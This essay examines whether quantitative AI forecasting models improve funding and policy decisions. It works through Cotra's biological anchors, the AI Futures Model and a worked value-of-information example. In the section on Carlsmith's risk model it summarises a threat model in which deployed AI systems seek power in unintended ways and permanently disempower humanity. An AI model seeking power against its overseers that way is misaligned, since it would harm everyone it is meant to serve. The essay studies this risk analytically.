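# Evidence that quantitative AI forecasting models improve strategic and funding decisions

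## What are quantitative AI forecasting models, and whose decisions are they meant to inform?

Quantitative AI forecasting models use assumptions about artificial intelligence to calculate numerical forecasts of its future. A timelines model estimates the probability that AI will reach a stated level of ability by a given date. A risk model estimates the probability or size of harm from AI. The best-known models concern transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and the catastrophes that might come with it. A few research groups and one large philanthropic funder have built most of the detailed models since 2020, and they offer the results to people who must make decisions now about funding, research and law.

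The basic idea dates back to at least 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with that of the brain and predicted human-level AI by 2010. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that prediction and his 1999 revision, which moved the date to 2040. Modellers now usually publish a range of years with probabilities instead of a single year, as Moravec did. A range is more useful to someone making a decision but much harder to interpret.

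### Distributions, medians and Monte Carlo simulation

A probability distribution over dates divides 100% among the possible years, usually with some left for "later than the model runs" or "never". The median is the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. At the end of 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the modellers at the AI Futures Project, gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The median alone doesn't show that the range of later dates is much wider than the range of earlier ones. A foundation deciding whether to spend its money in the next three years or spread it over twenty has reason to care about both ends of the distribution, and two forecasters with the same median of 2032 can disagree about both. News coverage can omit the spread altogether. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for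 its possible destruction of humanity*, for example, gave 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence.

Most of these spreads come from Monte Carlo simulation. The modeller gives each uncertain input a range of values with probabilities instead of a single number. A computer draws a random value for each input and calculates the resulting date. It repeats this thousands of times, and the dates form the output distribution. If 3,000 of 10,000 runs reach the milestone before 2035, the model's probability for that outcome is 30%. Correlations between inputs also affect the distribution. The AI Futures modellers link the inputs for coding progress and research skill, so runs in which AI masters coding early also tend to show fast progress afterwards.

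Simulation cannot add information that the inputs lack. One input to the timelines model from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, is how quickly trained human judges can tell real text from text that a model wrote. Epoch had no reliable data on this, so it ran an internal poll and entered a skewed distribution with a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. These figures summarise colleagues' opinions, although the decimals make them look like measurements.

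### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra built one of the most influential timelines models while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI (TAI) model. In a podcast interview (Filan, 2021), she described "transformative" as a tenfold speed-up in growth, with the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

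Half of the model estimates how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. For the hypotheses that carry most weight, the formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the AI performs in a "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much data as a human takes in during one second. P is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, and K·P^α converts that number into the rounds of feedback that training needs. H is the number of subjective seconds each round lasts, which is how long it takes to find out whether a change made the system better or worse. Cotra centred F on 10^16, ten times her estimate for the human brain, and P on 3 × 10^14. She was most uncertain about H, for which she considered everything from one second to several years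 plausible. Because the formula multiplies by H, the result varies in proportion to it.

To span the possibilities Cotra used six "anchors", comparisons with biology that each imply an amount of computation, and weighted them by plausibility. Epoch AI's summary of the model gives these values:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
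| Neural network, short horizon | H between 1 and 1,000 subjective seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | H between 10^3 and 10^6 | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | H between 10^6 and 10^9 | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
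| None | Every anchor is far too low | – | 10% |

The other half of the model projects how much computation a developer could afford. Cotra assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. The probability for a given year is the probability that the computation required is less than the computation a developer could afford. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's plain-language account of the method, estimated that training a model larger than a human brain on the hardest tasks would have cost around a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world.

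Cotra estimated the probability at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median from 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision, which seems wise because her distribution for the computation required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. She also described the report as a work in progress that did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

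### Six premises multiplied

Joseph Carlsmith, then a colleague of Cotra's, built a risk model that uses only multiplication. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers one way AI could cause an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. The scenario involves AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would involve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. Carlsmith split the scenario into six premises and gave each a conditional probability, meaning its probability if all the premises before it are true. The last column below shows the running product.

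| Premise | Conditional probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
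| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Written out, the calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

Every factor is Carlsmith's own judgment, and he acknowledged that their product is unstable. Low-end and high-end values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. By May 2022 he had raised it to above 10%. He also worried that using more premises might lower the total, because people hesitate to assign very high probabilities. He checked this with a three-premise version (65% × 35% × 20%) and again got about 5%, though by then he was used to the six-premise version. He regarded the total as a lower bound even for this kind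 of catastrophe, because one could happen without all six premises being true.

The first factor is a timelines forecast. Carlsmith drew it partly from Open Philanthropy's investigations of AI progress and invited readers to substitute their own estimates. Raising it to 90% and leaving the other factors unchanged gives an overall probability of about 7%.

Carlsmith did not set out to compare ways of lowering the risk, which limits how a funder can use his estimate. Halving any one of the six probabilities halves the overall estimate, so a funder can't tell from the calculation alone whether to prefer technical research that lowers the probability of premise 3 or emergency planning that lowers that of premise 5. That choice depends on what each reduction would cost and whether anyone knows how to achieve it.

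### The AI Futures Model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that described a rapid run-up to superintelligence. The group's December 2025 model starts from a measured trend, whereas Cotra's started from the brain. The trend comes from METR, which tests AI systems and tracks the "time horizon" of AI agents. This is the length of the longest coding tasks the agents complete at a set success rate, measured by the time a human would need. The modellers extend the trend until it reaches an Automated Coder, an AI so capable that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They slow the trend to account for slower growth in chips and staff, and speed it up to account for the help that AI gives to AI research.

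The next stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human AI researchers obsolete. The speed of this stage depends heavily on "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and picking and interpreting experiments. The last stage ends at superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project defines as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The speed of this stage depends on how quickly research taste improves compared with how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs, and with only taste improving, each doubling of AI's boost to research takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster instead, which can lead to runaway progress.

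Only some of the inputs are based on data, and the modellers call the others intuitive guesses. They also adjust the output by hand, so the published date partly reflects their opinion of how far to trust the model. Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for automated coding, but he moved it to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

The group has revised its forecasts throughout 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's trend had steepened. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways of dating the milestone, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. METR then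 estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast in November that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027. This forecast relied on several simple extrapolations and on the model. Because the model had given an acceleration of that size less than a 4% chance, the group kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate.

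In August, the AI Futures Project made explicit that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government cannot read them as a forecast of what will happen if it intervenes. The modellers also began to simulate the training of the leading AI system, which lets them estimate how much a policy restricting computing power would delay the milestones. This makes the model more directly relevant to a policy decision than Carlsmith's multiplication, because they can use it to compare outcomes with and without the policy, at least on their own assumptions.

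### Producers and users

Epoch AI collects data on computing power, spending and AI performance, and builds models from them. It also programs and runs simulations for other people's models, such as the one by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy presented in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks many people for forecasts in organised tournaments. With Hadshar, it ran tournament forecasts of some of the quantities in Cotra's model through her calculation. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the forecasters' own overall timelines were longer than the ones their answers implied. People can therefore supply a model's inputs and still not accept its output, so a decision-maker who consults both the forecasters and the model has to choose which to act on.

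Philanthropic funders have the closest ties to the models of any users. Open Philanthropy, which has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025, asked Cotra for her report and employed Carlsmith. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* put Open Philanthropy's resources at $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety. Such a funder must decide how much to give to AI rather than other causes, how fast to spend, and which projects to back.

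Cotra told Filan that the most important threshold for those choices was whether transformative AI was plausible within 10 to 20 years, with a probability in the tens of percent. If it was, Open Philanthropy would put more money into AI risk and could back narrower bets, because it could guess which institutions would build the technology and what kind of AI they would use. If transformative AI wasn't plausible for 30 years, slower work would become more appealing, such as programmes for high-school students and broad education in careful reasoning, and the people worth talking to would be the parents of future AI researchers. Cotra added that the same threshold mattered for persuading others to join the work.

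AI companies decide how quickly to build more capable systems, and how much security and safety work to finish first. Lifland and colleagues want them to slow down together. They argue that the companies are not on track to make the goals of a Superhuman AI Researcher reliably match what people intend, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one. Companies are unusual users of a timelines model because they hold private data that outsiders must estimate, and their own plans affect the date being forecast. In October 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, the Irish Examiner reported.

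Governments decide which safeguards to require and who must adopt them. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, a group that includes models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The AI Diffusion Framework, a US rule issued in January 2025 and later withdrawn, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed such thresholds by 2028. Regulators need such forecasts to judge whether a threshold will cover a handful of models or hundreds, and how many staff they will need to supervise them. This forecast is much narrower than a forecast of when AI will transform the world, and it can be checked in 2028 by counting the models above each threshold.

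## What would it mean for a model to improve a decision?

Kumar and Manning's forecast could prove accurate without having helped any regulators, because they might have hired the same staff without reading it. Murphy drew this distinction for weather forecasting in *What is a good forecast?* (1993). He called the match between forecasts and later observations "quality", and the extra benefit that decision-makers get from using the forecasts "value". He called the match between a forecast and what the forecaster really believes "consistency". The AI Futures Project's manual adjustments improve consistency but don't necessarily improve quality or value.

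For a funder, company or government, the relevant quantity is decision value. This is the expected result of a decision made with the model minus the expected result of the default decision, the one they would have made without it. An expected result is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Once a funder has acted on a model, nobody can observe the default decision, so anyone who claims the model helped has to estimate what that decision would have been.

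### The value of information

Decision theorists study a general version of this question using the value of information, which is how much better someone can expect to do by learning something before choosing than by choosing straight away. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, credits the first published definition to the philosopher Janina Hosiasson in 1931. Philosophers usually cite I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will change the best choice.

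Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows that the proof depends only on the order of two operations. Someone who chooses without the information has to pick one act for all the possible findings. Someone who waits can pick the best act for each finding. If g(k, A) is the value of act A when the finding is k, multiplied by the probability of k, then:

Σₖ max_A g(k, A) ≥ max_A Σₖ g(k, A)

The left-hand side is the expected value of waiting. It can't be smaller than the right-hand side, because a person who waits can still pick the same act every time.

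The theorem guarantees that consulting a forecasting model can do no harm only under assumptions that Skyrms spells out. The information has to be free. Obtaining it must not change the facts that matter, as happens when someone strikes a match to check that it is dry. The decision-maker also has to expect to update correctly on the information and then choose the best act. A timelines model can violate all of these assumptions. It costs money to build, a forecast of rapid progress could attract investment that speeds progress up, and a funder may trust the output more than it deserves.

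The standard proof also assumes that the decision-maker has a single probability for each possibility. Many people have only a rough range for transformative AI, such as 10% to 50%. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs, at least under the plausible existing rules for how they should decide.

### A choice between two projects

Suppose a funder must choose between Project S, which suits short AI timelines, and Project L, which suits long ones. If transformative AI arrives by 2030, S returns 10 units of benefit per $1 million and L returns 3. If it doesn't, S returns 2 and L returns 6. If p is the probability that transformative AI arrives by 2030, the expected return per $1 million is 2 + 8p for S and 6 − 3p for L.

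These numbers are invented, but the projects have real counterparts. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques look most valuable in the 2027 scenario. Outreach to students, support for candidates for junior political office and work to build up AI safety in China look better in the later scenarios, because these projects take a long time to produce results.

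The break-even probability is the value of p at which the two projects are equally good:

2 + 8p = 6 − 3p, so p = 4/11 ≈ 0.36

The funder should choose S if the probability that transformative AI arrives is above 0.36, and L if it is below. The same threshold follows from what the funder gives up with each mistake. Choosing S when transformative AI doesn't arrive gives up 4 units and choosing L when it does gives up 7, so the threshold is 4/(4 + 7), or about 0.36.

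Doctors face the same calculation when they decide whom to treat. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. This doctor's threshold is a 10% risk, which amounts to treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The guide adds that if a model put a patient's risk at 40%, nobody could use it to decide without knowing whether 40% was high or low. Funders have the same problem with timelines models. The models supply p, but funders need to estimate what each project would achieve to find the break-even point to compare p with. The threshold that Cotra described for Open Philanthropy was a rough break-even of this kind.

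Before consulting any model, the funder thinks p is 0.25. The expected return is then 4 for S and 5.25 for L, so the default decision is L.

Now suppose the funder can consult an informative model, whose output is 0.55 a quarter of the time and 0.15 the rest of the time. "Informative" here means that the funder can take these figures at face value, so that transformative AI really does arrive in 55% of the cases where the output is 0.55. (The two outputs average 0.25, as they should if the funder's starting estimate was sound.) At 0.55, S returns 6.4 on average and L 4.35, so the funder switches to S. At 0.15, S returns 3.2 and L 5.55, so the funder stays with L. The expected return from following the model is:

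0.25 × 6.4 + 0.75 × 5.55 = 5.76

This is 0.51 more than the default. The whole gain comes from the quarter of cases in which the funder moves the grant. An output of 0.15 makes the funder more confident in L but doesn't change where the money goes.

A perfect model would always predict correctly whether transformative AI was coming, and following it would return 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. No forecast of this event can therefore improve the return from this decision by more than 1.75. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which presents a system for forecasting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, scores forecasts against the same two reference points, giving 1 to a perfect forecast and 0 to the best strategy based only on long-run frequencies. Anything worse than that strategy scores below 0. On such a scale, the informative timelines model scores 0.29.

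### When a forecast cannot change the choice

Suppose instead that the model's outputs range only from 0.20 to 0.35. All are below 0.36, so the funder always chooses L, as it would without the model. The expected return stays at 5.25, and the model is worth nothing for this decision, even if its probabilities are exactly right.

Pettigrew retells a story by the statistician Leonard Savage about a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He realises that he would buy whether the Democrat or the Republican won. He can therefore buy now, and a forecast of the election wouldn't help him decide, however good it was. Similarly, *Practical guide to building machine learning-based clinical prediction models using imbalanced datasets* points out that a clinical model may predict deaths very well and still not be useful if knowing that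 a patient is at high risk doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

A model that is worthless for one decision can be valuable for another, because the break-even probability depends on the options. In Vickers and colleagues' example, a drug carries a 1% risk of a side-effect as serious as the heart attacks it prevents. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, it is worth giving only to patients whose risk is above 10%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold drops to 5%. Similarly, if the funder learned that project S returned 2 + 12p instead of 2 + 8p, the break-even probability would fall from 0.36 to 0.27. A model whose output is 0.35 a third of the time and 0.20 otherwise was worth nothing before, because both outputs are below 0.36. Now the funder would move the grant to S whenever the output was 0.35, which would add 0.42 to the expected return.

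Real estimates of these returns are very uncertain. Forethought estimates that the future, provided that AI does not take over, is worth 30–50% more if AI research is automated by 2035 than if it is automated by 2027. At the upper figure, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. A funder who accepted this would lower the estimated return of S when AI comes early, which raises the break-even probability. Forethought describes the note containing these estimates as rough and isn't very confident in its conclusions, so two reasonable funders could believe the same timelines forecast and still make different decisions because their break-even probabilities differ.

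### When the output carries no information

In the most awkward case for anyone evaluating these models, the outputs are again 0.55 a quarter of the time and 0.15 otherwise, but they have no connection with what will happen. The probability of transformative AI by 2030 stays at 0.25 whichever figure appears. A funder who follows the model now puts money into S a quarter of the time for an expected return of only 4:

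0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 5.25 = 4.94

Following the model loses 0.31 compared with ignoring it, since the funder treats uninformative outputs as evidence. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because a funder who knew the outputs were uninformative would have kept the estimate of 0.25 and chosen L.

| Model the funder follows | How often the grant moves from L to S | Expected return | Decision value |
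|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 25% | 7.00 | +1.75 |
| Informative, outputs 0.55 and 0.15 | 25% | 5.76 | +0.51 |
| Outputs between 0.20 and 0.35 | Never | 5.25 | 0 |
| Uninformative, outputs 0.55 and 0.15 | 25% | 4.94 | −0.31 |

The grant moves equally often with the perfect, informative and uninformative models. A funder's statement that a model changed a grant is therefore consistent with a large gain, a modest gain or a loss. The statement is evidence of the model's persuasive value, meaning its power to change beliefs or win support, which can be high even when the model is uninformative.

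The funder can't detect the problem from their own calculations either. A funder who believes the output of 0.55 will expect S to return 6.4 and will calculate a gain of 0.51 from using the model, whether or not the model is informative. In an example from Pettigrew, four equally likely states of the world, numbered 1 to 4, are arranged in a ring, and a person learns evidence that rules out only the state opposite the true one. If the true state is odd, both of its neighbours are even, so the person becomes two-thirds confident that the state is even. A bet on "even" that wins 4 or loses 6 now looks worth taking, but it is certain to lose. If the true state is even, the person is led to make a losing bet on "odd" in the same way. Learning the evidence seems worthwhile when judged by the beliefs it produces, but it guarantees a loss of 6 when judged by the person's earlier beliefs. Pettigrew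 prefers to measure value from the earlier beliefs for this reason, and the argument applies with some force to anyone who assesses a forecasting model by assuming that its forecasts are right.

If a decision recurs often enough, an evaluator can compare the results the forecasts implied with the actual results. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), which evaluates weather forecasts by the decisions they lead to, calls the difference between expected and observed costs the "cost gap". Measured in returns instead of costs, the gap for the uninformative timelines model is about 0.8, because the funder expects 5.76 and gets 4.94 on average. The model whose outputs stay between 0.20 and 0.35 can have no gap, yet it adds nothing. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* therefore requires low costs as well as a small gap.

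There is an exact condition for when following a model beats ignoring it. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, derives it for medicine. Using a model is better than treating nobody if, among the patients it flags for treatment, the disease is more common than the threshold. Choosing L by default is like treating nobody, so the model helps this funder only if transformative AI arrives in more than 36% of the cases in which the output would move the grant to S. If q is the true probability in those cases, then:

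decision value = (share of cases in which the grant moves) × 11 × (q − 4/11)

This gives the gain of 0.51 when q is 0.55 and the loss of 0.31 when q is 0.25. When q is 0.40, it gives a gain of 0.10, even though the model's output of 0.55 is then a serious overestimate. So a model can be quite inaccurate and still improve a particular decision, as long as its output is on the same side of the break-even point as q.

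A funder's default choice determines which errors in estimating p can do harm. If the funder would otherwise choose L, an overestimate can move money to S when it should have stayed in L. An underestimate can do the reverse when the default is S.

A poor default can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose the funder would have picked S on a hunch, despite thinking that p was 0.25. The expected return of that default is 4, and even the uninformative model raises it by 0.94, because it sends the money to L most of the time. This is a real improvement under the definition of decision value, but it doesn't show that the model has foresight, since the funder could have had an expected return of 5.25 by calculating from the original estimate of p. It makes sense to compare a model with both the best choice available without it and the choice the funder would actually have made.

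A further question is how far a funder should defer to a model. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's probabilities instead of your own. The paper allows deference to be limited to some subjects, since people rely on a weather forecaster for tomorrow's weather but not for whether to throw out old bananas. Even within one subject, "any decision" is a demanding standard. A timelines model would have to be a better guide than the funder's own judgment at every possible break-even probability, but the choice between S and L tests it only at 0.36. Good results from one grant decision are therefore fairly weak evidence about whether to use the model for the next one.

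### Good decisions and lucky outcomes

All of these figures are averages, so the better decision can easily have the worse outcome. Suppose the informative model's output is 0.55, the funder switches to S, and 2030 passes without transformative AI. S returns 2, where L would have returned 6. The switch was still the better decision given what the funder knew, and 45% of such switches turn out this way. Conversely, switching because of the uninformative model is the worse decision, but it has a 25% chance of returning 10 instead of 3.

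Pettigrew describes how even true information can lead to a worse result. Someone thinks that sunny, windy and rainy weather are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 whatever the weather, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. The expected value of going out is 7, so they plan to stay in. Then they learn that it isn't raining. The expected value of going out rises to 10, so they go out, find that it is windy, and get 6 instead of 8. They made no mistake, and the information was worth having on average.

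We can therefore learn very little about a model from the result of one grant. After a switch to S, the chance of success is 55% if the model was informative and 25% if it was not. An evaluator who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely would, after one success, be about 69% confident that the model was informative.

### Costs, delay and choices of degree

The discussion so far assumes that the model is free and instantaneous. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes the buying price of information, the most that a decision-maker should pay for it. A funder with $100 million to put into S or L should pay up to about $8.9 million for the informative model, because the remaining $91.1 million, invested using the model, would return as much on average as the full $100 million in L. For a $1 million grant, the limit is about $89,000. The money at stake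 therefore matters as much as the quality of the forecast, and an elaborate model is easier to justify if it informs many large decisions. The price should include staff time and any other resources the model uses. Wheeler describes the standard Bayesian view that when free information appears to do harm, learning it had a hidden cost.

One such drawback is delay. If waiting for the model reduced the returns of both projects by more than 8.9%, the funder would do better to choose L immediately. Delay would probably hurt S more, since its benefits depend on work done before 2030. If delay affected only S, the model would lose all its value once S's returns had fallen by 32%, because L would then be as good as S even at an output of 0.55. Long-timelines work can suffer too, and Forethought warns that funders cannot always postpone it without harm. Waiting makes most sense when a grant would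 be hard to reverse, and less sense when the funder can start with L and move the money later.

Funders also rarely have to put everything into one project. Suppose returns diminish, so that a project receiving a share x of the budget yields √x times its full return. The best share for S is then a²/(a² + b²), where a is 2 + 8p and b is 6 − 3p. At the funder's original estimate of 0.25, S should get 37% of the budget. At 0.20 it should get 31%, and at 0.35 it should get 48%. Even small changes in p therefore change the split, whether or not p crosses a break-even point.

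However, they don't change the expected return much, because moving money between the projects makes little difference near the best split. The model with outputs of 0.20 and 0.35, which added nothing in the all-or-nothing choice, raises the return from 6.60 to about 6.62. Splitting the budget also shrinks the gains and losses from following the other models. The informative one gains 0.14 instead of 0.51, and the uninformative one loses 0.13 instead of 0.31. A funder who spreads money across projects will therefore change its allocations more often in response to forecasts, but each change will do less good or harm.

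## How can a model that informs be told apart from one that only persuades?

A funder who reports that a forecast changed a grant decision has not shown that the forecast helped, because in the S and L example the decision changed just as often when the outputs were worthless. Researchers who study how governments use evidence have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s. They start by asking what officials used the research for.

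### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

The standard classification of how research is used goes back to Carol Weiss, who studied the role of social research in US public policy. *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making* sets out its three main categories. Instrumental use means applying research in a specific and direct way, such as by adopting or dropping a programme. Conceptual use means changing how you look at an issue. Symbolic use means citing research to justify a position you already held.

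The same timelines model could be used in all three ways. A foundation might move a grant from student outreach to computer security because the model's median forecast moved ten years earlier. A civil servant might read about the model and start to think that AI could speed up its own development, without making any decision. The head of an AI company who had already decided to raise more money might put the forecast in a pitch to investors.

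Weiss's 1979 list had seven types of research use. One of them, according to *Use of post-graduate students' research in evidence informed health policies*, is tactical use, in which decision-makers refer to research to delay a decision or deflect criticism. A government that commissioned an AI risk model to delay a law would be doing this. *Determinants of using children's mental health research in policymaking* adds imposed use, in which people use research because their organisation requires it.

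Only instrumental use connects a particular choice to a particular forecast. A study of how global health organisations use mathematical models of vaccine-preventable diseases counts use as instrumental only if someone can trace the decision to a specific piece of research. Symbolic use is harder to identify. *Looking both ways*, a review of methods for assessing the influence of research on policy, points out that policy-makers may not admit to it or even be aware of it, so researchers may have to judge their motives. Asking funders whether a model changed their minds is therefore a weak test, since someone who used it symbolically could sincerely answer yes.

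A funder's close work with modellers also isn't enough to show that their model informed its decisions. *Looking for interaction*, a study of Dutch local health officials, found that instrumental and symbolic use of research both increased when officials were involved in it. If the same holds for AI, a funder that commissions its own timelines model is more likely both to act on it and to cite it in support of what it already wanted to do.

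### Why conceptual use is valuable and hard to trace

Conceptual use was the most common kind among the Dutch officials. *Type, frequency and purpose of information used to inform public health policy* reports that staff at public health agencies also used research mainly to understand issues, and relied more on other information for specific actions. Weiss argued in 1977 that officials use research more to understand a problem than to find the answer. Conaway, who recommends Weiss's article to educators, thinks this is probably far more common than the instrumental use that people assume. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise the usual picture of a lone decision-maker who starts with a question, looks for research, weighs it and applies it.

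Changing how someone thinks can be worth more than changing one of their probabilities. The S and L calculations assumed that the funder already knew about both projects. A funder who had only considered L, and who thought the probability of early transformative AI was 0.5, would gain 1.5 units per $1 million just from learning that S existed. The funder would gain this even if the forecast that introduced S was badly wrong.

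But this influence would be very hard to trace afterwards. The idea might affect a decision years later, when the funder has read dozens of other things and forgotten where it came from, and no document would connect it to the grant. *Looking both ways* suggests that such influence may still be measurable, and a researcher could ask people for their views before and after they read a forecast, though a model that only persuades would change their views too.

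Misleading ideas spread in the same way and are just as hard to trace. The assumption that more use of research leads to better-informed policy is untested, according to *Determinants of using children's mental health research in policymaking*. So a claim of conceptual use needs some account of what the person learned and why it was true or useful.

### Signs that a decision depended on the output

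If a model only persuades, its users will tend to reach the same conclusion whatever number comes out. If they are using it for information, a different number should sometimes lead them to a different decision. An outsider can look for this dependence in several ways:

| Observable sign | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The user wrote down and dated a default decision before seeing the output | Whether the choice changed, and that the user wasn't just justifying a choice already made | That the new choice was better, or that the user recorded the default honestly |
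| The user's choices follow the output in either direction, towards short-timelines work when the forecast gets earlier and away from it when the forecast gets later | That the choice depends on the number as well as the general message | That the number is informative, since a funder can faithfully follow noise |
| The change goes against the interest of the user or the model's producer | That symbolic use is unlikely, because people don't need an excuse for something they didn't want to do | That the choice was right, or that outsiders have correctly judged what the person wanted |
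| The user reconsiders when someone finds an error in the model | That the user was relying on the calculation and didn't simply like the conclusion | That the corrected model is right |
| The user keeps the same choice when the output moves but stays on the same side of the break-even probability | That the user is comparing the output with a threshold | That the user consulted the model at all, unless they wrote down the threshold beforehand |

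The second sign is probably the hardest to fake, because it requires several decisions and a forecast that has moved both earlier and later. If someone asks for more money whenever the date moves earlier, and says the risk is still urgent whenever it moves later, they are not basing their decisions on the date.

The fifth sign is easy to misread. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%. They agreed that either figure was high enough for society to need a plan. Both therefore put the break-even probability for making a plan below 20%, so a model that moved Erdil all the way to Kokotajlo's estimate would not change that decision. It could still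 matter a great deal for a narrower choice, such as whether to abandon a project that will only produce results in 2035.

A funder who trusted the uninformative model in the S and L example could satisfy every row of the table and would still be worse off for having trusted the model.

### What did *AI 2027* change?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a good case for testing these signs because it probably had far more readers than any other timelines forecast. It combined a story about the next few years with research supplements, including one with a timelines model. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that it was not a recommendation and that their goal was predictive accuracy. They also hoped to start a broad conversation about where AI was heading. In that respect they were mostly aiming for conceptual use, so it would be unfair to call the project a failure just because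 few decisions can be traced to it.

The AI 2027 scenario prompted public discussion. The AI Futures Project reported in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* that within a few weeks almost a million people had visited the scenario's website and 166,000 had watched an interview about it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* analyses nine items on Chinese-language platforms, from mainstream news to personal blogs. A video about the scenario by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2025) had 8.9 million views by that December, but the organisation acknowledges that it doesn't have good data on who is watching or whether the video changes what they do.

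Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027* too. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for the New York Times on 15 May in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. His interview with Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), followed six days later and covered the potential effects of AI on society. Reaching a vice president within weeks is a considerable success for a small non-profit.

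A decision that Vance made differently as a result is much harder to find. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasts his hesitancy about the technology with the Trump administration's support for deregulation and data centres. Acting on that hesitancy would have meant going against his own side's policy, which is the third sign in the table. But the worries Axios describes, about the personification of AI and certain uses of it, have little to do with when a superhuman coder will arrive. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his thinking might translate into policy.

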